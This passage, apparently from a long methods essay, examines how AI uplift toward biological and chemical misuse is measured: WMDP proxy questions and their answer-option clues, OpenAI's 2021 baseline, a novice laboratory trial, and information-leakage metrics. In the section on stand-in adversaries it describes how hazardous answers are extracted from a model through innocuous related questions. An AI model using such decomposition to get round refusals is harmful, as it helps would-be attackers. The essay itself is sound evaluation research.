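| A safety-trained model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models fail in at least four of five runs | 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity |

The last step, which is the most relevant to the comparison condition, removed most of the questions that a safety-trained model had refused, because weaker open models answered them correctly too often. Some of those correct answers may be due to the multiple-choice format, which lets a model reject implausible options. Even so, a refusal achieves little if the adversary can get the answer from a model they can download.

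The filter is sensible but not strict. A model guessing blindly among four options would fail at least four of five runs about 63 per cent of the time, while one with a 90 per cent chance of being right would almost never fail that often. The agreement filter is riskier, because Brown and colleagues take agreement among strong models as a proxy for correctness. If the three strong models shared a mistake and the weak models happened to give the true answer, the question would pass and the weak models' correct answers would be marked wrong.

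To check that the new biology questions were hard because they require ability in biology, Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse. They combined the models' results on existing biology tests into a single measure of general ability in biology, then compared the models' ranking on that measure with their ranking on the new questions. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for the new questions and 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP.

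With only ten models, 0.11 is indistinguishable from no relationship. A provider who used the WMDP score to judge whether a new model is more helpful than an older one would learn very little. Some of the 0.94 probably comes from the filtering, since questions that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong will tend to rank strong models above weak ones. But the filters don't guarantee the order of the models in between, so it is still decent evidence that the questions measure ability.

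The size of the uplift depends on which open model is used as the weak model. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that scored close to random guessing on these questions. Brown and colleagues report similar uplift with other leading open models. However, two of the three models in their agreement filter, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also free to download. The filter treats the three models' shared answer as correct, so DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 would score close to full marks on the retained questions. With either of them as the comparison, no guarded model could show appreciable uplift.

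The smaller model can still be a reasonable choice, because the largest downloadable models need expensive hardware that not every adversary can buy or rent. But the choice of model is as much an assumption about the adversary as the list of profiles in Φ is, and an uplift figure is hard to interpret without the name of the weaker model.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

Developers' safety policies also need a comparison condition, since they require stronger safeguards once a model gives certain people too much help. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit one. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") enough for them to create known threats. OpenAI judges that help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

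Zhang and colleagues' trial departs from both halves of this definition. Most of their ten non-STEM participants, who had degrees in subjects like English and film, wouldn't count as novices under it because they had no relevant technical background. Their control group searched the web of 2025, which includes four more years of papers, videos and forum posts than the web of 2021. If the later web is more useful, the trial understates the gain over OpenAI's baseline. No trial can recreate that baseline exactly, since a volunteer who avoids chatbots during the trial may still remember what they learned from one before it.

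OpenAI uses different comparisons for different subjects. For AI research, the framework measures a model's contribution against the work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up operations, but the framework doesn't give a date for "existing". OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused the same outcome with existing tools (its example is tools from 2021).

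OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses two different baselines in one table. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The second tier repeats the 2021 baseline. A model can fit both descriptions. Suppose a search engine with built-in AI already explains how to bake rye bread as well as a baker would. A new model that explains it equally well has no advantage over the search engine but a large one over the tools of 2021. If bread were the hazardous subject, the model would fit the first tier by one baseline and the second by the other. A cautious reader would apply the higher tier, so the 2021 baseline would determine the model's classification.

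The wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Applying a clear baseline still requires judgement. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would carry out an attack, and that they can't definitively predict real-world misuse.

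Anthropic has used human trials for the same kind of decision. According to Zhang and colleagues, it ran extended trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the notable uplift it found was one reason it placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. They note that such trials typically assess one model at a time, and that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. A single-model trial more closely matches what a provider controls, but the measured uplift depends on whether the control group may use the provider's previous model.

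### A fixed date or the present day

OpenAI's 2021 baseline stays the same as new systems appear. Marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues define it, is measured against pre-existing technologies, which include each new one as soon as it is available. The two comparisons can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

Suppose people with only web search answer a quiz question correctly 5 per cent of the time. A provider has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and five models are released one after another.

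| Model | Accuracy with it, per cent | Gain over the previous model | Gain over web search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 26 | 7 | 21 |
| D | 33 | 7 | 28 |
| E | 40 | 7 | 35 |

Under the moving comparison, no model exceeds the limit, although accuracy has risen eightfold by the end, but under the fixed comparison model B already exceeds it. Switching to the log ratio doesn't fix the moving comparison. The steps then add up correctly to 3 bits, but they shrink from 1.26 bits for model A to 0.28 for model E, so each later release looks even less important.

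The moving comparison has another weakness when the provider made the earlier models itself. If model D is a hosted service, its provider could still withdraw it, so unlike a library, it isn't a permanent source of information. Counting D as part of the background lets the provider use its past leakage to justify its next release. This objection is much weaker for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the copies.

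The fixed comparison has the opposite problem. Suppose model E is free to download and a second company then builds model F, which is exactly as helpful. Measured against web search alone, F adds 35 points and needs stronger safeguards. But anyone F refuses can use E instead, so the safeguards mostly inconvenience honest users of F and change little for adversaries. The second company could fairly object that it has to guard knowledge that is already public.

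The company's complaint depends on E being a real substitute. Adversaries have to know that E exists and be able to run it, and some will give up rather than install a model. The order of release also matters. If E and F come out on the same day and each company counts the other's model as background, both report a gain of zero, although together the models have raised accuracy from 33 to 40 per cent. If nobody else had released a model, the rise would be from 5 to 40 per cent, and both companies would still report zero.

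OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and other companies' releases can then affect how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer.

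Separating the two questions is better than using one comparison for both. A threshold with a fixed date records how much help models now give, and the decision about safeguards can consider what refusing would achieve. But OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards are weaker than they look. The more dangerous the other developer's release, the easier it is for OpenAI to judge that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the overall risk. Staying more protective than a competitor with almost no safeguards is also not demanding. The requirement to announce the change may therefore be the main constraint, because it lets outsiders dispute OpenAI's judgement.

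Evaluators can apply the same separation to measurement by reporting each model's gain over web search without AI and its gain over the best model that people can already download. A human trial would need three groups: one with web search alone, one with web search and the downloadable model, and one with web search and the new model. Detecting the second gain would take far more participants. Suppose each person answers one question, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 20 people in each group to distinguish 5 per cent accuracy from 40 per cent, but about 740 to distinguish 33 per cent from 40 per cent. A trial with only 20 people in each group could therefore show the combined gain of all five quiz models over plain web search, but would usually report no significant gain from the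 latest one.

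## What counts as being able to answer a hazardous question

An uplift figure also depends on how the evaluator decides whether someone can answer the question. The evaluator might record the probability a person gives to the right option, count correct choices, ask for every true statement in a list, mark a written answer, or watch the person carry out a task. The same person can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

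### One piece of knowledge, several scores

Suppose the question is which of five planets have rings: Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Uranus or Neptune. (Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune do.) An evaluator could print four lists and ask which one is right:

- Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune
- Venus, Jupiter and Uranus
- Mars and Neptune
- Venus and Neptune

Someone who is guessing picks the right list one time in four. The evaluator could instead print a box beside each of the five planets and accept the answer only if every box is right. There are 32 ways to fill in the boxes, so the same person would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If an assistant then gives the full answer, the IIL is 2 bits with the lists and 5 bits with the boxes, although the person has learned the same thing.

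The gap between the two formats is wider when the assistant reveals only part of the answer. If it says only that Venus and Mars have no rings, the person can rule out three lists and be certain of the fourth, so the IIL is still 2 bits. With the boxes, the person must still guess about three planets, so the chance of success is 1/8 and the IIL is 0.25 bits. An instruction to tick three planets would leave only ten ways to fill in the boxes, giving away 1.7 of the 5 bits before the assistant has replied.

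| Score | What it captures | What it misses | Result of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the right option | Changes in confidence | Whether the person could answer without options | 0.25 with four options |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Which option the person prefers | Confidence, and answers reached by elimination | 0.25 with four options |
| Select all that apply | Knowledge of every part | Partial knowledge | 0.03 with five statements |
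| Written answer marked by rubric | Order, reasons and detail | Skill in carrying it out | Whatever a generic answer earns |
| Completing a task | Ability to act | Progress that stops short of the end | Usually close to 0 |

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial took eight tests. Three were select-all-that-apply, two had a single right option, one asked for short written answers and two were long practical exercises on a computer. The select-all questions had between four and ten statements. Guessing would get about 6 per cent of questions right with four statements and 0.1 per cent with ten. The control group's 5.1 per cent on the virology test could therefore be slightly worse than guessing or about fifty times better, depending on the number of statements.

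A common correction for guessing is

(score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

A person who gets 55 per cent on a four-option test scores 40 per cent after correction for guessing. The correction puts different formats on one scale, but it assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. It doesn't account for someone who can rule out two options and guesses between the other two.

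### Marking written answers

Multiple-choice questions don't test knowledge of a procedure well, so evaluators often ask for a written plan and mark it against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A rubric has a guessing rate too. Under a ten-point rubric for the bakery's rye loaf, anyone who has baked bread will earn the marks for heating the oven and letting the dough rise. An evaluator can measure the guessing rate by marking a few answers from people who know about bread in general but nothing about this loaf.

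The marks also depend on the marker, which may be a language model. To check it, an evaluator can have experts independently mark a sample of the same answers. Raw agreement overstates the marker's reliability. Suppose the expert and the marker each award a certain point to 90 per cent of answers, and they agree on whether to award it for 90 per cent of answers. Two markers who awarded the point at random at those rates would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which applies the guessing correction to agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

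Random marking errors shrink the difference between two groups. If the marker gets one decision in ten wrong in each direction, a real gap of 20 percentage points appears as 16. A bias towards fluent writing is more dangerous in an uplift trial, because people with an AI system tend to hand in fluent answers. Suppose 30 per cent of the answers in each group deserve a point. If the marker also awards it to 5 per cent of the undeserving answers in the control group and 20 per cent of those in the AI group, the scores are 33.5 and 44 per cent, a false uplift of over 10 points. Hiding which group wrote an answer doesn't prevent this, since the style remains visible. The marker therefore has to be compared with experts separately for each group, and the experts have to judge content more reliably than the marker does.

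### A public stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues took the questions for their experiments from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

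Li and colleagues used proxy questions because a public collection of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself help an attacker. The questions test knowledge that precedes the dangerous kind, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. A proxy test for opening the bakery's safe might ask how combination dials work, how a similar lock opens, or what order locksmiths write dates in. None of these answers is enough to open the safe, but someone who gets them all wrong probably can't open it.

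The test is therefore better at showing that a model can't help with misuse than at showing that it can. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence. GPT-4 scored 81.6 per cent on the biology questions when they tested it, but that score doesn't measure how close anyone was to causing harm.

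O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wrote 1,000 further questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models that had learned little of the subject in training still answered well when given the abstract that contained the answer. A low WMDP score is therefore weaker evidence that a system cannot answer hazardous questions if the system can search the web. But a person could often run the same search, so the system's results may add little to what that person could find alone.

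To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They compared two models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on the public questions. The scores were similar, both before and after an attempt to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. This is useful evidence that the public questions track more sensitive ones, but it comes from only two models. The withheld questions were also written through the same process and have the same four-option format. If the format contains clues to the answers, both sets are likely to contain them, and the check wouldn't reveal it.

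### Clues in the answer options

The multiple-choice format contains clues to the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46 per cent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Three language models that were given the four options without the question scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent, about twice the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One of the three had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

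All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions in the version that O'Brien and colleagues used. We would expect about 180 if their successes were unrelated, so the models were probably responding to the same clues. Using some of these clues could take real knowledge. For example, someone who knows that Venus has no moons can reject "Venus, because of its many moons" without seeing the question. Other clues, such as which option is longest, require no knowledge of the subject.

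On a four-option question, an adversary who can find the right option half the time from the options alone has about 1 bit left to gain instead of 2. IIL accounts for this if the evaluator measures the adversary's own prior, as Glukhov and colleagues did, because the clues in the options are present before and after the replies. An evaluator who assumes a prior of 0.25 would count information from the options as leakage from the assistant.

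O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. They also prepared a version in which the model never sees the options together. The evaluator attaches each of the four answers to the question in turn, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, adjusts for length and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for only 1,076 of the original 1,273 questions, because the others, such as those with an "all of the above" option, make no sense without the full list.

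One of their models, trained on text without the hazardous material, scored 39.9 per cent on the full set, 34.7 per cent on the robust subset and about 25 per cent, the guessing rate, when it couldn't compare the options. The same model can therefore seem to know a fair amount about the subject or nothing at all, depending on the test format.

The robust subset also contains clues, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models missed it. Calculations from the published accuracies show that the three models still score about 34, 29 and 27 per cent on this subset without seeing the questions. The 34.7 per cent is therefore about what the best of them gets from the options alone.

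A low score could also mean that a model is bad at multiple-choice tests. To examine this, O'Brien and colleagues gave two models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the model that had seen the hazardous material stayed about 10 points ahead. This is good evidence that the gap between the models reflects knowledge, even though neither model's absolute score measures that knowledge well.

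Researchers still use the original questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), on erasing knowledge from models, uses accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to measure how much a model has forgotten. A drop in accuracy may partly reflect a worse ability to read the answer options, so a second test without visible options would strengthen the claim that the model has forgotten.

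### Thirty-nine sessions in a laboratory

People can almost never complete a hands-on task by guessing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest published trial using such tasks. Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

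The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, including videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read forums but not post on them, and filters blocked every known AI tool. The 77 people in the other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The people who assessed the samples and analysed the data didn't know who was in which group.

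Participants received goals but no instructions. First, they took a basic test of measuring liquids, then moved on to a sequence of three core tasks, starting with cell culture. They could also attempt a separate measurement task. The materials were harmless, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four participants with the models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent).

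| Task | Completed, with models (of 77) | Completed, without (of 76) | Ratio of completion rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Second core task | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Third core task | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Separate measurement task | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, at 68.8 against 55.3 per cent. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6 times in 100 (P = 0.059).

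### How the endpoint decides the verdict

The cell culture result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the analysis covers only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 51 of 64 succeeded with the models and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). Both P values need some caution because the tests were one-sided, looking only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers also tested cell culture and three other tasks separately, without correcting for the number of tests. They argue that each task reflects a distinct skill, which is reasonable if readers care about each skill for its own sake. It is less reasonable for a reader who picks out the best result afterwards, because with four independent tests and no real effect, the smallest P value would be 0.059 or lower about 22 per cent of the time.

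Other measures favour the models more clearly. People with the models completed cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Hong and colleagues also divided the cell culture task and the three later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The group with the models led on 21 steps. It did not lead on the final step of the second core task, a step required to complete the core sequence.

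A lead on 21 of 22 steps is considerably weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few more people starting a task can produce a lead at every step. Hong and colleagues dealt with this by modelling the furthest step that each person reached. For the four tasks, the probability that the models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, which is decent evidence of faster early progress.

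The threshold for success also affects the result. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers cut the output required for success on the third core task to a fifth of the original figure. They had supplied too little material to make the first target realistic. Under the new criterion, 14 people with the models succeeded, compared with 9 without. Under the task's separate halfway criterion, 10 people in each group succeeded.

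After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to fit one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The estimate averages over tasks with different room for improvement. For example, 78 per cent of the control group passed the liquid-measuring test, so no assistant could have raised that rate by a factor of more than 1.29.

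The registered outcome is not very informative, mainly because completion rates were low. From pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to complete the core sequence. They expected 58.5 per cent of the control group to complete the second core task and 42 per cent to complete the third, but only 18 and 12 per cent did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80 per cent chance would require over 300 people in each group.

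Whether the trial rules out the effect it was designed to find depends on whether that effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The expected improvement was a 2.1-fold increase, or 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the observed ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so a 2.1-fold increase remains possible, but the interval for the difference is −9.9 to 6.9 points, which excludes 21.6. The models of 2025 clearly didn't enable a large share of these novices to finish the sequence in eight weeks, but they could have doubled the number who finished if that number was very small without them.

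Hong and colleagues also tested whether the models helped some kinds of people more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people completed the later tasks. The benefit did not clearly vary with reasoning ability, biology experience, experience with language models or number of YouTube searches. People with better reasoning scores succeeded more often in both groups. This relationship was significant only in the control group, but the two estimates were nearly equal (odds ratios of 1.95 and 1.84), so the difference in significance isn't evidence that the models made reasoning matter less. The trial was too small to measure the overall benefit precisely, so it was also unlikely to detect differences in benefit between kinds of people. Most participants were also close to novices, with an average experience score of about 5 out of 30, so there was little variation in experience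 to compare.

### Knowing, being sure and being able to act

People with the same quiz score can differ greatly in what they would do with their knowledge. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer 100 four-option questions and get 55 right. Ana is certain of 40 answers, all correct, and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right. Ben is 55 per cent sure of every answer, and Cleo is 95 per cent sure of every answer. The correction for guessing gives each of them 40 per cent, although only Ana knows 40 answers and guesses the rest.

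Suppose they act like the cautious adversary, who gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, and so answers only when at least 90 per cent sure.

| | Right answers | Answers acted on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 55 | 100 | −350 |

Evaluators usually test whether people know what they know by checking their calibration. They group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. Cleo fails, because only 55 per cent of the answers she was 95 per cent sure of are correct. Ana and Ben both pass, although Ben can't tell his right answers from his wrong ones. Evaluators therefore also need to count the correct answers each person gives with high confidence.

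An assistant can change a user's confidence without changing their accuracy. Fluent but unreliable replies could make Ben behave like Cleo, who acts on every answer and is wrong nearly half the time. Replies that identified which of his answers were right would let him act on those 55 without a mistake. A calibration test before and after the replies would distinguish these cases. It would need data like the confidence ratings that Zhang and colleagues' participants gave every half hour.

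The same problem may have appeared in the laboratory trial. For the second core task, participants had to choose their own materials from a long inventory. People with the models submitted their first requests sooner but requested the right materials at about the same rate as the control group, and the models often gave wrong details for this task. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. A survey of people who haven't tried a task with a model may therefore be a poor guide to how much the model helps.

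Acting on a correct answer takes further skill. A baker's apprentice may know the rye recipe, be rightly sure of it and still ruin the loaf, because recognising when the dough is ready takes practice. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because some of the skill they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the experts who write test questions do.

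Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16 on written tests is much higher than the ratios of about 1.8 for cell culture and 0.8 for the whole core sequence. The two trials used models from the same year, but they differed in participants, time and tasks, so the gap may not come only from the difference between knowing and doing. Poor use of the models could also explain part of it. Heavier users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, which is some evidence against that explanation, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

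The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Newer models and more practised users could do better than these novices did in 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

A future trial could separate the three abilities by asking participants to write down their plan and how confident they are in it just before each attempt. If most failures followed wrong plans, better answers from a model could help a great deal. If most followed correct plans that participants were already sure of, a model that only supplied information would add little, and its measured leakage would overstate the danger.

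## Language models as stand-ins for the adversary

A human trial takes months, and participants can't unlearn a helpful reply. An evaluator can restart a language model from the same state as often as they like, and can read its prior and posterior from its next-token probabilities instead of asking how confident it is. Glukhov and colleagues did both in their experiments, with a small language model as the adversary and a larger one answering its questions.

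### The measurement step by step

1. Choose multiple-choice questions that have an answer key.
2. Show the stand-in a question with its options labelled A to D, and read the probability it gives to each letter as its next token. These probabilities are its prior.
3. Let the stand-in see another model's responses.
4. Show it the question again and read the probabilities again. These are its posterior.
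5. Calculate the IIL for the correct option, which is the posterior times the logarithm of posterior over prior.
6. Repeat the process several times for each question, then average over runs and questions.

In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, the responses came from related questions that looked harmless on their own.

In the planet quiz, suppose Jupiter is option C. If the stand-in gives C a probability of 30 per cent before it sees the responses and 80 per cent afterwards, the IIL is 0.8 × log₂ (0.8 ÷ 0.3), or 1.13 bits. Calling these probabilities the stand-in's beliefs is convenient, but taking the term literally causes several problems with the method.

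### One answering model, two leakage figures

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) chose 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B supplied the responses. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each about a tenth of its size, stood in for the adversary. Each made five attempts at every question for which its answer was uncertain. The table gives the mean IIL with its standard error.

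| Stand-in | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

Five runs on the same question resemble each other more than runs on five different questions do, so running 35 questions five times each gives far less information than 175 independent measurements would. Glukhov and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a standard tool for repeated measurements.

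On biology, the same answering model leaked 1.6 times as much to Mistral-7B as to Llama-3.1-8B, but the samples are small. If the two averages are independent, their difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.24, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 13 per cent of the time. Glukhov and colleagues published a larger version of the experiment in 2025, with 744 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, four answering models and three stand-ins. Mistral-7B again generally gained the most information, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

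The averages exclude questions for which the stand-in's answer was nearly settled before it was given any responses. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what an adversary learns about things they don't know, but it makes the average higher than it would be over the whole test. If a stand-in's answers to 10 of the 35 biology questions were already settled and correct, a mean of 0.95 over the other 25 would be about 0.68 over all 35.

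The 2024 rule also has a small inconsistency. Glukhov and colleagues kept questions on which the stand-in's entropy was above 0.5, and added in a footnote that this leaves it less than about 97 per cent sure of any one option. But a stand-in that is 97 per cent sure has an entropy of at most 0.24 bits, when the other 3 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining options. An entropy above 0.5 requires the top probability to be below about 0.93 if entropy is measured in bits, or about 0.88 in natural units. The 2025 version has the same footnote but a threshold of 0.25, which does correspond to 97 per cent in bits. So the 2024 threshold or footnote was probably changed without the other, and the entropies are probably in bits.

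The looser 2025 threshold lets in more confident mistakes, which can produce very large scores. In one four-option question from that version, the stand-in gave the right option a probability of 10 per cent and a wrong one 84 per cent. After receiving the responses, it gave the right option 98.5 per cent, which produced an IIL of about 3.25 bits.

### Why the two readers differ

Mistral-7B's average could be higher because it knew less at the start, asked better questions or drew better conclusions. A lower prior alone can raise the average. Suppose two stand-ins both end up 90 per cent sure of Jupiter, one from a prior of 10 per cent and the other from 40 per cent. The first has an IIL of 2.85 bits and the second 1.05 bits.

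Each stand-in also chose its own questions, so the two read different responses. Their averages may also cover different questions, because the exclusion rule uses each stand-in's own entropy to decide which questions count. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that their stand-ins are hard to compare because they differ in ability and initial probabilities.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving both stand-ins the same fixed transcript, so that a gap between them can't come from the questions each chose to ask. If the evaluator also compares them only on test questions where they start from similar probabilities, any remaining gap mostly reflects inference skill. Having each stand-in read both transcripts is better still. The table shows invented results for two stand-ins that both start at 0.25. Each entry is the average probability a stand-in gives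 to the right option after reading.

| | Responses to the first reader's questions | Responses to the second reader's questions |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second reader | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When each reader sees only the responses to its own questions, the results are 0.9 and 0.5, and most of that gap comes from the questions. Giving a reader the other's transcript changes its result by 0.3, while giving the same transcript to the other reader changes the result by only 0.1. Someone who ran only the first comparison might conclude that the first reader reasons much better.

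### Reading a belief off a letter

A language model may begin its answer to a multiple-choice question with a sentence instead of a letter, so A to D might have a combined probability of only 4 per cent. Evaluators usually rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 1. Otherwise, a stand-in whose combined probability for the letters rose from 0.5 to 1 would seem to have learned something even if all four were still equally likely. But if the combined probability is very small, the rescaled figures may have little to do with what the model would actually write. Reporting the combined probability before and after the stand-in receives the information being tested shows whether either problem is serious.

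The order of the options also affects the measured leakage. Suppose a stand-in has no information about a question but is biased towards the letter A, giving it 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. It then reads responses that contain nothing relevant to the question but happen to remove the bias, so every letter gets 25 per cent. The IIL is 0.33 bits if the right answer is B, C or D, and −0.37 bits if it is A. The average over the four positions is about 0.16 bits, when it should be zero.

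Randomizing the order of the options stops any position from having a consistent advantage, but it doesn't remove those 0.16 bits. To remove them, the evaluator has to show each question in several orders, so that every option appears once under each letter, and average the probabilities for the right option before applying the formula. In the example, the average is 0.25 both before and after, so the IIL is zero.

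Other ways of measuring a model's confidence give different results. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared three of them on school-level science questions. Without any supporting text, GPT-4o's average confidence in its own answers was 0.93 when the researchers asked the model to state it, 0.62 by token probability, and 0.87 when they asked each question repeatedly and counted how often the answers agreed. The model was right about 70 per cent of the time. After it read a passage that supported the right answer, its confidence rose by 0.06 as stated, 0.18 by token probability and 0.10 by agreement, so the measured gain was three times as large by token probability as by the model's own statement.

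If a model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, one can instead estimate the prior by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but this works badly for small priors. If the right option never comes up in 20 attempts, its estimated prior is zero and the formula gives an infinite leak.

It isn't clear that a model acts on any of these numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes tests of how well a model's confidence predicts which questions it will decline to answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence based on token probabilities scored 0.68, stated confidence 0.64 and the two together 0.72. The model's internal activations predicted its choices considerably better. For the cautious adversary, who acts only when sure enough, a leakage figure based on token probabilities could therefore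 miss part of what determines the decision to act.

Poor calibration distorts the score more directly, since a stand-in that is too sure of a wrong option produces an oversized IIL when new information corrects it. The usual remedy is to fit a correction on other questions with known answers. One correction may not be enough, because calibration can change when the model is given a passage to read. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average gap between GPT-4o's token-based confidence and its accuracy on the science questions was 0.28 without a passage and 0.08 with a supporting one. An evaluator who adjusted confidence by the same amount in both conditions would get at least one wrong.

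### A placebo for text

A stand-in can also become more confident after reading irrelevant text. Suppose it gives each of the four planets 25 per cent, reads a page about bread, then picks a planet at random and gives it 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. It is still right a quarter of the time, but the average IIL is 0.44 bits, because the formula adds a lot for a correct guess and subtracts little for a wrong one. The chemistry averages in the 2024 experiment are about that size, if they are in bits. An average IIL can't rule out that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved this way, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

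In a placebo control, the evaluator gives the stand-in irrelevant responses of the same length and style and calculates the IIL as usual. The 2024 and 2025 experiments compared each stand-in only with itself before it had read any responses.

Existing evidence doesn't settle whether a placebo would raise or lower a model's confidence. When Kim and colleagues gave two models irrelevant passages taken from other questions, token-based confidence fell for both on all three sets of questions. GPT-4o's confidence on science questions fell from 0.62 to 0.57, and its accuracy fell from 71 to 68 per cent. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports the opposite effect for unfinished reasoning. A model's stated confidence in the same partial solution was higher on average when there was additional context around it. An evaluator therefore has to run the placebo on each stand-in and can't use a correction from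 another study.

The choice of placebo also matters. Kim and colleagues found that text from an unrelated field disturbed the models less than text from the same field that answered another question. A stand-in that ignores a placebo from an unrelated field might therefore still be thrown off by irrelevant text from the same field. Swapping whole transcripts between questions on the same subject is probably the best option, because it changes only the relevance of the text.

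If the placebo lowers the stand-in's score, subtracting this negative effect would raise the leakage estimate. A real adversary can ignore a useless page, as Xu and colleagues assume with their condition of optional ignorance, so it is better to treat a negative placebo effect as zero.

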